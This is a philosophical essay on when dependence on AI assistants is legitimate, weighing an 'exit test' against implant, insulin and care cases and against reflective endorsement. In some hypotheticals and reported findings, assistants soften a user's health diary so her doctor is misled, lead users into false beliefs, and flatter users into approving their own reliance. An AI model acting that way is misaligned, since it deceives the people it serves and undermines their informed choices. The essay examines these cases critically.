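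An exit can also make it reasonable to rely on an assistant more. Suppose the chance of a bad result is 60 percent. Ana would expect to lose $16 if she were locked in for two quarters, so she should refuse. With the $5 backup, she would expect to gain $27, so the assistant is worth trying.

These sums show what is prudent, and an imprudent choice isn't usually illegitimate. If Ana neglects a cheap backup, she may regret it, but she has wronged nobody. She could fairly complain, though, if the provider made the backup expensive. At a 30 percent risk, she would pay up to $24 to keep her way back. If A blocked exports from her calendar and raised the cost of the backup to $30, she would sensibly give it up and be $19 worse off than if A had not blocked them.

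### Whether customers who can leave keep a provider honest

Ana may notice that her assistant has become worse, but the provider has to notice too. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which Taylor discusses at length, Hirschman treated exit and voice as two ways for managers to find out that their organization is failing. The argument from correction builds on this:

1. Providers make mistakes and let services decline.
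2. They correct these problems more reliably when the problems cost them something.
3. Customers impose that cost by leaving, or by complaining when the provider believes they might leave.
4. So people who rely on a provider they can't leave rely on one with less reason to correct its mistakes.

Customers often don't have to carry out a threat to leave. Hirschman thought complaints work best when everyone understands that the customer could leave, even if she never mentions it.

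But he also warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first. His best-known example is a public school in decline. The parents most willing to fight for it move their children to private schools, which leaves the remaining children without their best advocates and puts little pressure on the school to improve, since it depends less on fees than a private school does.

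Something similar could happen with AI assistants. Suppose an update makes A leave the dates out of its diary summaries. A thousand people keep illness diaries with A, and fifty of them notice the fault, can describe it clearly, and have the savings or technical skill to switch to another assistant. Ana can manage eight days of unpaid work.

| Work needed to leave | Who leaves | What happens to Ana |
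|---|---|---|
| 40 days | Nobody | Fifty people complain, and A may listen |
| 9 days | The fifty | She can't leave, and the best critics have gone |
| 1 day | Anyone who wants to | She can leave, and A has reason to listen if she complains |

Ana is worse off when leaving takes nine days than when it takes forty. Taylor thinks this pattern is common. As exit becomes easier, the better-off leave first, and the most vulnerable people lose protection until leaving becomes easy enough for them too. He concludes that the state should make exit even easier for those who have the most trouble leaving. On this reasoning, an export tool that works only for people who can install a programming language could leave Ana worse off than no tool.

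Taylor's evidence for the last stage is limited. He cites studies in which poor students at charter schools improved faster than similar students at ordinary public schools. This suggests that exit helps those who use it, but not that the schools they left became better.

Even when everyone can leave easily, a provider may learn too little from departures. If fifty users quietly leave provider A for provider B over missing dates, A sees the lost subscriptions but not the reason, unless someone tells it. Users got GPT-4o back in August 2025 by protesting, though OpenAI may have listened partly because they could cancel.

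The argument also doesn't require that every user be able to leave. If A gives everyone the same product and enough of its customers can leave, it has to keep the product good for them, and Ana benefits even if she is stuck. This protection disappears if A can treat people differently. A long diary and two years of nightly conversations are good clues that someone won't leave. A could give those users a cheaper and less careful model, and the customers who could leave would see nothing wrong with the model they got.

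## Dependence that cannot be ended and still seems acceptable

Someone with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin and would die within days or weeks without injections. She has no effective exit, because for nearly all such patients every alternative to insulin leads to serious illness or death. Yet hardly anyone would call her reliance on insulin illegitimate. If it is legitimate, the form of the exit test that requires an effective exit is false.

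A city dweller depends on the food supply almost as completely. She has no land and would starve before her first harvest. The philosopher Eva Kittay remarks in *Dependency* that people accept the need for food as a condition of life and have built family meals and cuisines around it.

The case closest to Ana's is a blind woman who lives alone and wears glasses with a camera. When no one else is there, an AI assistant describes what is in front of her, reads her medicine labels, and finds the right door in an unfamiliar building. Her case is less clear-cut than Ana's, since blind people lived alone long before AI, and she could use a cane or call a sighted volunteer by video. But suppose she lost her sight late in life, works in a different building every week, and would lose her job and her home without the glasses. Her reliance then fails the exit test too, although wearing the glasses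 seems plainly sensible.

People who cannot stop depending on insulin or food are not at fault, but the arrangement that supplies them could be. If one man owned all the insulin in a country and sold it only when he felt like it, a diabetic would still be right to inject it, but the arrangement would be badly wrong. Anyone who wants to save the exit test therefore has to examine what makes the usual arrangements for insulin and food acceptable, and whether the same is true of AI assistants.

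Suppose only one company makes the blind woman's glasses. Over three years, the assistant in them has learned which of two identical boxes holds her blood pressure tablets, what her neighbors look like, and where the pavement is broken.

### Leaving the supplier

A diabetic who needs insulin can't give it up, but she can often change brands, with a doctor adjusting the dose. A city dweller who relies on shops for food can walk to another one. If switching suppliers counts as an exit, both pass the test, so neither is a counterexample to it.

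This works because one manufacturer's product can do much the same job as another's. The blind woman has no such option while only one company makes the glasses. Even if a competitor appeared, its glasses could read a street sign on the first day but could not tell her which box was which until a sighted person had gone around the apartment with her and taught the new assistant. If she could export what the old one had learned, she would be in much the same position as a diabetic changing brands.

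Saving the test this way has a price, though, because it would no longer detect people who have come to need assistants in general.

### Where the need came from

It seems worse to create a need and then sell the remedy than to meet a need that already existed. Insulin companies and grocers, for example, meet needs they did not create. Kittay draws a related distinction between inevitable dependence, as in infancy or serious illness, and dependence that society imposes on people.

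We can learn little about whether it is safe to depend on a supplier from whether the supplier created the need. The owner of the only well in a desert did not make travelers thirsty, but he can still charge them everything they have. Creating a need is also not always wrong. A surgeon who transplants a kidney usually leaves the patient needing anti-rejection drugs for as long as the kidney lasts, and most patients gladly accept that.

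Some of the blind woman's needs come from her blindness, and others come from relying on the glasses. Since buying them, she has stopped putting tactile labels on her boxes and has let her cane skills slip. One way to separate the two kinds of need is to ask what she would need today if she had never bought the glasses. The company can't excuse the rest by saying that she was already blind. Similarly, Ana's illness and her friend's move explain why she needs someone to talk to at night, but not why it has to be something that already has two years of her history.

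### Whether anyone can cut her off

In many countries, a public health service or insurer has to pay for a diabetic's insulin, and several companies make it, so she doesn't have to rely on anyone's goodwill. A city's food comes from thousands of farms through competing shops, and a government would probably step in if the shelves stayed empty.

This is the best explanation of why these arrangements seem acceptable, but it implies that a person doesn't have to be able to leave as long as nobody can cut her off. Accepting it means giving up the exit test as a necessary condition for healthy reliance.

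Having several producers isn't always enough to protect people who depend on a product. Three companies make most of the world's insulin, and in the United States their list prices rose for years while some patients rationed their doses. Price caps have since helped many of these patients, but not all.

The blind woman has neither competing producers nor a law to protect her. Her contract probably allows the company to end the service after some notice. Two groups of people with medical implants have already experienced this kind of dependence on a company.

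### The bionic eyes

Second Sight, a Californian company, made a retinal implant called the Argus II for people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that can cause blindness. A camera on a pair of sunglasses sent video to a small processor, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 points. The glasses transmitted the pattern to electrodes in the eye, and the wearer saw rough shapes in black, white and gray. In Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022), Terry Byland, a user, says he could see the painted stripes of a crosswalk, which helped him stay inside them.

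More than 350 people received the Argus II eye implant. In July 2019 the company told them it was dropping the device to work on a brain implant, but promised to maintain its support "for years to come" (Strickland and Harris, 2022, *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants*). Eight months later it ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold nearly all its equipment. It didn't tell the users. One of them, Ross Doerr, needed an MRI scan to check for a brain tumor and could not find out whether the scan was safe with the implant.

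*Brain-computer interface commercialization*, a review article, says the end of support left some users blind again. The journalists' accounts offer only limited evidence for this. The sudden failure they describe in most detail, Barbara Campbell's, happened in a New York subway station in 2013, while the company was still in business. The company's collapse did take away promised upgrades, the chance of a replacement implant, and the staff who could answer a doctor's questions. Byland's implants still worked in 2022, but he knew that nobody could fix them if they failed.

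Second Sight had not caused anyone's blindness, so the need clearly existed before the supplier. That did not protect its users, because no other company made compatible parts. Some could have managed without the implant, as they had before, and one had already given up on it after disappointing results. But a person who stopped using the device would still need the company, because the implant stayed in her eye unless a surgeon removed it, and her doctors would need advice about it.

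### The implant that predicted seizures

Rita Leggett had had epilepsy since birth, apart from a few years in her teens. In 2010, surgeons in Melbourne placed a strip of sixteen electrodes on her brain as part of the first human trial of a device from NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. As Kenneally (2021) describes in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, software learned the electrical patterns that came before Leggett's seizures, and a handheld unit showed a red light when one was likely. The warning gave her time to take medication, and she stopped having seizures.

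In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of funding, and surgeons removed Leggett's implant. Nobody would have been there to help if the battery had run out, a wire had broken or the site had become infected. Leggett received no counseling afterward.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with one trial participant over six years. She felt more capable with her implant and reported lasting trauma after losing it. Gilbert and colleagues see this as potential evidence that the removal infringed her rights, because it took away abilities the implant had given her. Other papers call her Patient R, and *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) names her as Leggett.

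We can't tell from her case how common such harm is. The device worked remarkably well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Another participant, Hannah Galvin, hated hers, which flashed warnings of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, and was relieved to lose it.

The case does show a weakness in one baseline for managing after exit, that of being as well off as before the reliance began. By that baseline, Leggett would count as managing if she went back to her old seizures. But during those three years she had learned to trust herself as she never had before, and she lost that too. Her old life had also been dangerous, since she had once broken her jaw in a fall during a seizure.

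### Consent and continued support

Leggett had volunteered for a trial, and trials are temporary. One developer interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* considers it a gray area whether companies are to blame for not providing access afterward. Researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit personally, and participants still agree to take part.

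Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, reply that a person's agreement, before surgery, to the implant and its later removal can be valid and still not justify removal once she has lived with the device for years, because she could not have known beforehand what losing it would be like. They suggest that researchers ask for consent again at intervals, and that people be able to leave a study without giving up the implant.

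A right to refuse removal would have done little for Leggett by itself, because nobody would have maintained the device. She also needed someone to pay for its upkeep. Patients can lack this funding even when the manufacturer survives. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* points out that insurers can refuse to pay for maintaining a device because it is still experimental.

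The *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* summarizes a proposed definition of abandoning a patient with an implant. Abandonment includes failing to provide the basics of consent, failing to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's labeled lifetime, and failing to address immediate safety needs. Second Sight's silence about MRI scans seems to be a safety failure of this kind. Leggett's case is less certain, because the definition leaves failed trials to be judged case by case. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* notes that such proposals are not a universal legal rule.

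Unlike removing either implant, withdrawing an AI assistant requires no surgery. That spares users the physical risk, but it also lets a company withdraw an assistant from thousands of people in an afternoon.

### When dependence invites exploitation

Second Sight and NeuroVista left people without support because they ran out of money. A company that stays in business might exploit its users instead. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued that a dependent person is open to exploitation when four conditions are all met.

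| Goodin's condition | Insulin from a public health service | Glasses from one company | What could remove the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side has more power | yes | yes | Users who bargain as a group |
| The weaker side needs the resource to protect vital interests | yes | yes | Work and a home that depend less on it |
| The weaker side has no other source | often, if nobody else will pay | yes | A rival or a human alternative |
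| The stronger side decides at its discretion whether to provide it | no, because the patient has a legal right to it | yes | An enforceable duty to supply |

Removing any one condition is enough to prevent this kind of exploitation. An effective exit would give the blind woman another way to meet her needs, and a duty to supply her would take away the company's discretion. Either would protect her, so on Goodin's account she doesn't need to be able to leave.

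His wider theory, in *Protecting the Vulnerable*, is that our responsibilities depend on how vulnerable other people are to our actions, not only on promises and contracts. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a blog post, quotes his view that duties to a dependent person "both precede and constrain any bargain" with her. If he is right, the terms she accepted don't release the glasses company from its responsibilities. Someone who thinks special duties arise only from consent would disagree, but even on that view, the company chose to sell her something she would organize her life around, and it is usually the party best able to prepare for its own failure.

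### Dependence as a normal condition

Goodin writes about the dangers of dependence, while the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought other philosophers had overlooked how ordinary it is. In a passage from *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), quoted in Patheos' *MacIntyre’s Revelatory Argument About Disability*, he complains that they write about the sick and injured as objects of kindness, and about moral agents as if they were always healthy and rational. He thought people need both the virtues that let them reason for themselves and those that let them acknowledge their dependence.

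In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) writes about her daughter Sesha, who at 40 could not speak, read or walk without help. No law or equipment could make her self-supporting. Her reliance on care is a stronger counterexample to the necessary form of the exit test than reliance on insulin. Under that form, her reliance would be illegitimate all her life, however good the care was. Being able to change carers wouldn't help much, because someone else would have to make the change for her.

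Many disability activists deny that needing help makes a person dependent. Judy Heumann, a founder of the independent living movement, defined independence as being able to make one's own decisions, regardless of who does the physical tasks. By that definition, the blind woman is independent when she uses her glasses. Kittay objects that the definition leaves out people like Sesha, who may be unable to make many decisions, and that it can cause carers to be overlooked. The two sides disagree about how much independence matters, but neither considers it shameful to need help.

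It is less clear how much of this applies to depending on a company. Kittay contrasts care with buying food. A shopper pays a middleman and never meets the farmer, whereas a carer has direct control over the details of someone's life. The blind woman buys her glasses as she buys groceries, but they are about as closely involved in her life as a carer would be. Kittay also values dependence partly for the trust it can create between people. She recalls the comedian Richard Pryor, who said he had learned to trust through having multiple sclerosis, because he needed someone's help to cross a room.

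A company's software may be reliable without offering that kind of relationship. So although Kittay and MacIntyre give good reasons not to treat the blind woman's dependence as a defect in her, they don't show that she can safely depend on this company. Kittay herself holds that trust has to be met with trustworthiness.

### Exit or secured supply

These arguments support a weaker principle than the exit test:

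> Reliance is legitimate only if the person has an effective exit, or else a secure supply and an enforceable way to hold someone accountable for it.

A supply is secure if it would continue even if the company failed or lost interest. Accountability means that the user, or someone acting for her, can challenge the price, the quality and any harmful changes through a body that can order a remedy. Second Sight's users had a promise of support, but a company with no money or staff can do little to keep such a promise. The user needs accountability as well as security, because a rich monopolist could keep a service running for decades and still treat its users badly.

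The argument from domination led to a similar choice between an exit and enforceable limits on the provider. The implant cases add a requirement of continuity.

Suppose 2,000 people use the glasses, and the service costs $60,000 a month to run. A one-year reserve would take $720,000, which the users could fund by each paying an extra $10 a month for three years. An independent trustee would hold the money, along with a copy of the software and the right to license it to another company. If the manufacturer failed, the trustee would have a year to find a successor, and the users could spend that year practicing with their canes and relabeling their boxes.

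If no successor appeared, the service would stop when the money ran out, so the reserve would only give users more time to leave. That may be enough for the blind woman if a year's training would let her keep a job. A diabetic needs insulin for life, so extra time would not solve her problem. Her supply is secure only if some lasting institution has a duty to provide it.

If the only worry is that A might cut her off, Ana has an exit at night, because she could move to B. Her diary is less safe, because if A closed her account tomorrow, she would have neither an exit nor a secure supply unless she had already exported her history.

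### Could providers use this as an excuse?

A company might take the principle as permission to lock people in. Export tools cost money and help competitors, so it could promise a good service for life and make leaving impossible.

Households in England already depend on a water company they can't choose. A regulator limits their bills, and if a company becomes insolvent, the law provides for a special administrator to keep the water running. Yet people have spent years complaining about sewage in rivers and rising bills. Even when their supply is secure, customers can get a bad deal if accountability is weak.

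Water companies have a reason for offering no exit, because a second network of pipes would be enormously expensive. A has no comparable reason to leave the dates out of Ana's diary export. The principle therefore needs a restriction. A secure supply can make up for the lack of an exit if nobody could reasonably provide one, but not if the provider has blocked it. Without this restriction, a company could lock people in and then use their dependence to defend itself.

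Blocking exports would also make the supply less secure. If the glasses company failed, its successor would need to know which box held the tablets, which would require the same usable records a rival would need. The company could give the trustee a copy of these records and still refuse one to the user, but it could no longer claim that exporting them was too difficult.

Accountability would also remove much of the profit from lock-in. A would gain far less from keeping Ana if an independent body could order it to lower its price.

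The more serious problem is that a guarantee can end after people have lost the ability to leave. A later government might weaken the rules or stop funding the trustee, and by then the blind woman might not have used a cane for ten years. Whoever guarantees her supply should therefore also pay for some cane training while the glasses still work.

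## Why being able to leave is not enough

The blind woman's reliance on her glasses seems acceptable although she can't end it. Under the sufficient form of the exit test, reliance is legitimate whenever the person could stop. Refuting that requires the opposite case, in which someone could leave without much trouble but their reliance is still objectionable. Such cases are easy to find in Ana's life, because she has an effective exit from most of what she uses the assistant for.

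### A summary that reads too well

Suppose the one-page summaries of Ana's illness diary have been slightly too cheerful. She dictates "pain most of the day, slept four hours", and the summary mentions some discomfort. Her specialist concludes that she is doing fairly well and leaves the treatment as it is. Ana could move the diary to a notebook in six days, or two with an export. She doesn't, because the summaries are well written and she doesn't know anything is wrong.

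A rough sum shows how little her exit is worth here. Say the bad summaries cost her the equivalent of $50 a month in worse health, she has a 5 percent chance of noticing in any given month, and moving costs $120. On average she will take 20 months to notice, so

> expected loss = 50 ÷ 0.05 + 120 = 1,120

Abolishing the switching cost would save her $120. Doubling her chance of noticing would save her $500.

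Sharma and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub, when endangered species live there. The person could still write to the council or stop using the assistant at any time. Sharma and colleagues would count this as disempowerment anyway, because their definition concerns what happens to people, regardless of what they can still do. Satisfaction scores may not reveal the problem, since users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

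The best defense of the exit test is a stricter definition of effective exit, under which Ana can't really leave until she is likely to learn of a reason to. This handles the counterexample, but most of the protection then comes from the added condition, which would help Ana a lot even if leaving were hard. The condition is also difficult to meet. Nobody else gets Ana's summaries, and a reviewer who tried the assistant on an invented diary might get an excellent summary even if Ana's were poor. Her best protection is to compare an occasional summary with the entries herself.

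### The letter remains sent

Suppose a translation agency provides a third of Ana's income. At 3 a.m. one night she complains about the agency to the assistant, which agrees that it takes her for granted and offers to draft a letter ending the contract. She sends the letter twenty minutes later and regrets it by breakfast. She can cancel the assistant tomorrow, but that won't undo the letter, and by Thursday the agency has given her work to someone else.

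An employee who resigns on an assistant's advice can stop using the assistant, but that doesn't undo the resignation. The same is true of someone who ends a relationship or moves her savings. People can sometimes repair the damage, but that depends on whether the employer lets the resignation drop, whether the partner forgives them, or what prices have done since the savings were moved. In one pattern that Sharma and colleagues found, Claude wrote romantic messages for people, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. These conversations ran for 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Even users who could have stopped at any point would still have sent those messages.

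One could fairly object that this blames the wrong thing. Ana's friend might also have told her to quit, and nobody would conclude that people shouldn't rely on friends. Sending the letter was the irreversible step, and Ana chose to take it. This objection is right about advice in general. Many of the best things people do are hard to undo, and a rule against helping with irreversible acts would stop an assistant from helping someone resign from a terrible job.

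Still, the assistant changed how the letter got sent. Before Ana had one, an angry letter took her an evening to write. Suppose she started four a year and had thrown three away by the time she finished. Now the assistant drafts each letter in twenty seconds, while she is still angry, so she might send all four. Being able to cancel her subscription doesn't prevent any of the three extra letters, but holding everything she writes at night until ten in the morning might prevent them all.

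OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to take extra care with actions that may be impossible to reverse, such as sending an email. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend. The approved reply leaves the decision to the user and asks when things started to change, while the rejected reply tells the user that it's time to move on.

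### When the wish to leave disappears

Unlike Ana, who regretted the letter to the agency, someone whose preferences have changed may regret nothing. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory, called autonomy surrender, of how this could happen.

Each time a person hands a task to an AI, she gets the result and misses some practice. She loses little each time, so she doesn't notice. In their theory, Margondai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. Within a session, she may slip from making decisions to just receiving answers, which she can reverse by switching the AI off and thinking for a while. Over weeks to years, her skill decays, and only practice restores it. They predict that going back becomes disproportionately harder beyond a certain amount of delegation, which they call the "surrender threshold". Past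 it, she doubts her own judgment, finds uncertainty hard to bear, and is reluctant to disengage. In the final state, "preference inversion", she experiences her dependence as her own preference.

Preference inversion requires three conditions to hold together:

- She prefers to go on delegating the task.
- She can no longer do it unaided to the required standard.
- She discounts or denies the loss.

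Someone who pays an accountant and knows that she has forgotten how to do her own taxes meets only two of them. Margondai and colleagues would call that rational delegation.

The theory is a proposal, and Margondai and colleagues say it needs empirical testing. The studies they cite are about lost skill. In one, doctors who had worked with AI for several months found fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies without it than they had before. That doesn't show that the doctors came to prefer having the AI or denied what they had lost. Margondai and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their sources are preprints or show only correlations.

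Researchers could check whether the theory is wrong by following people for a long time and regularly testing them without AI. Ordinary skill decay would produce a steady decline, while the theory predicts that performance holds up for a while and then drops sharply. Researchers would have to examine each person separately, because many sharp drops on different dates average out to a gentle slope.

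A person with an inverted preference can still have an exit under the second condition, so she can be a counterexample. She may have a rival assistant or a human to turn to, and Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it. Suppose Ana's letter writing has decayed so badly that she needs five days of practice to get it back. She can bear eight, so she has an effective exit. She never uses it because she now thinks that writing her own letters was a waste of time, and that she could still do it perfectly well if she had to.

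The philosopher Jon Elster described something similar in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when it shifts to fit what a person can get, without her intending the shift. Unlike the grapes, Ana's letters were within reach all along, and she stopped wanting to write them while she was losing the ability through disuse.

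Elster also offers the exit test some support. He argued that if a person wants something and knows she is free to do otherwise, a lack of alternatives can't explain why she wants it. So if Ana knows she has an effective exit, she isn't just making the best of having no choice. But flattery or disuse could still have produced her preference, as in preference inversion.

A harder objection is that people's tastes change all the time, and Ana's opinions of two years ago have no special authority over her present ones. Plenty of people give up the piano and don't miss it. The phrase "discounts or denies" covers two attitudes. If Ana believes she can still write a good letter and she can't, she is mistaken, and she could find out by spending an afternoon trying to write one. If she knows she can't and doesn't care, an observer who accuses her of discounting the loss may only be disagreeing with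 her about what letter writing is worth. Margondai and colleagues' own account of rational delegation suggests that they would excuse her in the second case, at least if she sees clearly what she gave up. Preference inversion is therefore a good objection to reliance that rests on a factual mistake, but a weak one to a change of taste.

### A habit nobody questions

Every Sunday at six, Ana's assistant drafts a message to her aunt, who is eighty-four and lives abroad. Ana set this up during a busy month. She could stop today, and writing the messages herself would take five minutes a week. The drafts are accurate and do no lasting damage. If someone asked, she would still say that she wants to write to her aunt herself. But nobody has asked, and the draft is ready every week, so she sends it.

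A customer who procrastinates has at least decided to leave. Ana has never got as far as considering it.

People can overlook a better option for years even when they are free to switch. In February 2014 a strike closed many London Underground stations for two days, and commuters had to find other routes. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) estimates that about one in twenty of the affected commuters kept to a new route afterward, though they could have tried it before the strike.

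The same figure also supports the best reply, because the other nineteen went back to their usual route, which had apparently suited them well enough. Habits save attention, and a person who reconsidered every habit each week would get little else done. So Ana's failure to weigh her reliance can't be a fault in general, and the problem with the Sunday messages is that she would reject them if she did weigh them.

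### Approval on reflection

That suggests a different test, reflective endorsement, which is whether a person would approve of her own reliance after informed thought. The cheerful summaries fail this test because Ana would not accept them if she knew about them. An arrangement that lets her send angry letters in the middle of the night also fails, because she would not approve of it on reflection.

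Anthropic has adopted a standard of this kind for its model Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a person who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled. The passage doesn't require that the person be able to stop relying on Claude.

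OpenAI's wording focuses more on what users remain able to do. Its 2025 text rules out relationships that undermine a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". "Desire" goes further than the exit test because it covers someone who could see her friends this evening but no longer wants to. In the same text, OpenAI tells the assistant to help users build tools for managing in the world instead of making decisions for them. In March 2026 OpenAI also described a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't benefit her.

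In October 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 text of its Model Spec with a version organized around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of the five is human agency, meaning people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

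These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models don't always behave that way. A model following Anthropic's standard also has to infer what a user would endorse, often from very little information. Nothing in Ana's request for a Sunday message would show that she'd rather write it herself.

### Where the two tests disagree

A person may or may not be able to leave, and she may or may not endorse her reliance, which gives four combinations.

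| | She would endorse it | She would not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| She can leave | Ana's client letters | Ana's Sunday messages to her aunt |
| She can't leave | The blind woman's glasses | A user who asks an AI whether to get out of bed |

Someone who holds both forms of the exit test approves of everything in the top row, while someone who judges by endorsement approves of everything in the left-hand column. Both approve of Ana's reliance for the client letters, which she could take over in a day and is glad not to write. Both disapprove of the reliance of the user who can't get up without asking, provided that this person would be dismayed by it on a clearer day. Some people wouldn't be. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a "willing addict", who can't give up his drug and wouldn't want to if he could. He would belong in the left-hand column with the blind woman. Anyone who finds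 that grouping absurd will want a test that requires more than endorsement.

Endorsement is a better test than ease of exit for Ana's messages to the aunt. She could easily stop sending them, but that is no reason to think she should be sending them.

The example of the glasses is less simple. Judging by endorsement seems to give the right answer about the woman, who has thought about wearing them and is sensible to do so. But she might approve of wearing the glasses and still object strongly to a contract that lets the company end the service when it likes. Asking whether she endorses the whole package, including the contract, doesn't help much. She probably does, since she would lose her job without it, but people accept bad terms when the alternative is worse, so even her real approval doesn't make the terms fair.

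Ana's nights can't be placed in the table until someone specifies what she should compare them with. She approves of talking to the assistant if the alternative is lying awake, but she may well disapprove if it is the insomnia treatment she could have asked her doctor about a year ago. Endorsement needs a stated alternative, just as "managing" needed a baseline, and an assistant that always offers the bleakest alternative for comparison will always be endorsed.

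### When the assistant shapes the approval

Suppose Ana asks the assistant whether she relies on it too much. It lists the hours it saves her and mentions that her old letters were rather stiff. She thinks this over and decides she approves of her reliance, but the assistant supplied most of what she considered.

Training could make this worse. Companies train assistants partly on which replies people prefer, often using a preference model, a program that predicts those choices. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. They suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide for training, though people may also have a robust wish to defer. An assistant trained on such choices could become good at winning approval that users would withdraw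 after more thought.

Parents and friends shape what people value, so a test that required approval to be free of outside influence would disqualify everyone. In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed looking at how an attitude developed and asking whether the person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. Ana wouldn't mind that the saved hours persuaded her, because she did save them, but she would mind if she found out that her old letters were fine and that the assistant calls any letter stiff unless it wrote it.

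This is an improvement, but Ana may have picked up from the assistant the standards she would use to judge the process, such as her idea of what a stiff letter is. More thinking of the same kind won't reveal that, but rereading her old letters or spending a few weeks writing new ones might.

### What a month away would add

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that to learn which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have experienced both. Ana has lived with and without the assistant, but she last lived without it two years ago. A month without it would let her compare the two again, and the assistant couldn't try to persuade her to keep using it during that time.

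Some evidence from social media suggests that time away changes people's minds. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users in the United States to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Several weeks after they were free to return, they reported spending about 22 percent less time on the mobile app than the comparison group. Apparently they had been using it more than they wanted to, or wanted it less after being without it. The evidence for AI assistants is thinner. The ChatGPT users who stopped for two weeks reported using AI less afterward, but their account data showed no clear difference.

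A month without her assistant can also mislead Ana, so her verdict at the end of it isn't automatically truer than the one she gave before. She could overrate the assistant, because in the first week she will mostly notice the discomfort of stopping, and a skill that takes two months to recover will still look lost after one. She could also underrate it, because someone who can't use her assistant may decide that it was never much good, and someone who has put effort into abstaining will want to believe that the effort was worthwhile.

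It would be better to ask her three times and compare the answers.

| Before the month away | At the end of it | A month after going back | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | approves | She endorses her reliance |
| approves | disapproves | disapproves | The month taught her something |
| approves | disapproves | approves | Her view follows her situation, and neither answer is good evidence |

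Elster similarly distinguished learning from adaptation. A preference learned from experience should survive when a person's options change back, while one that adapted to her circumstances will tend to reverse. Ana should write her answers on paper, so that the assistant can't draw on the earlier ones when she discusses the later ones with it. She doesn't need a month for the messages to her aunt, since one Sunday would probably be enough.

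But only people who can stop for a month can run this trial. Ana can do it for her letters and, if she picks a month without an appointment, for her diary. A month of bad nights could hurt her more than the answer would help her, and the blind woman would risk her job. An effective exit therefore helps people find out whether they endorse their reliance, even where it does nothing to make that reliance legitimate. People without one need other evidence. The blind woman could talk to someone who gave up the same glasses and went back to a cane, though that person's job may have been easier to do without them.
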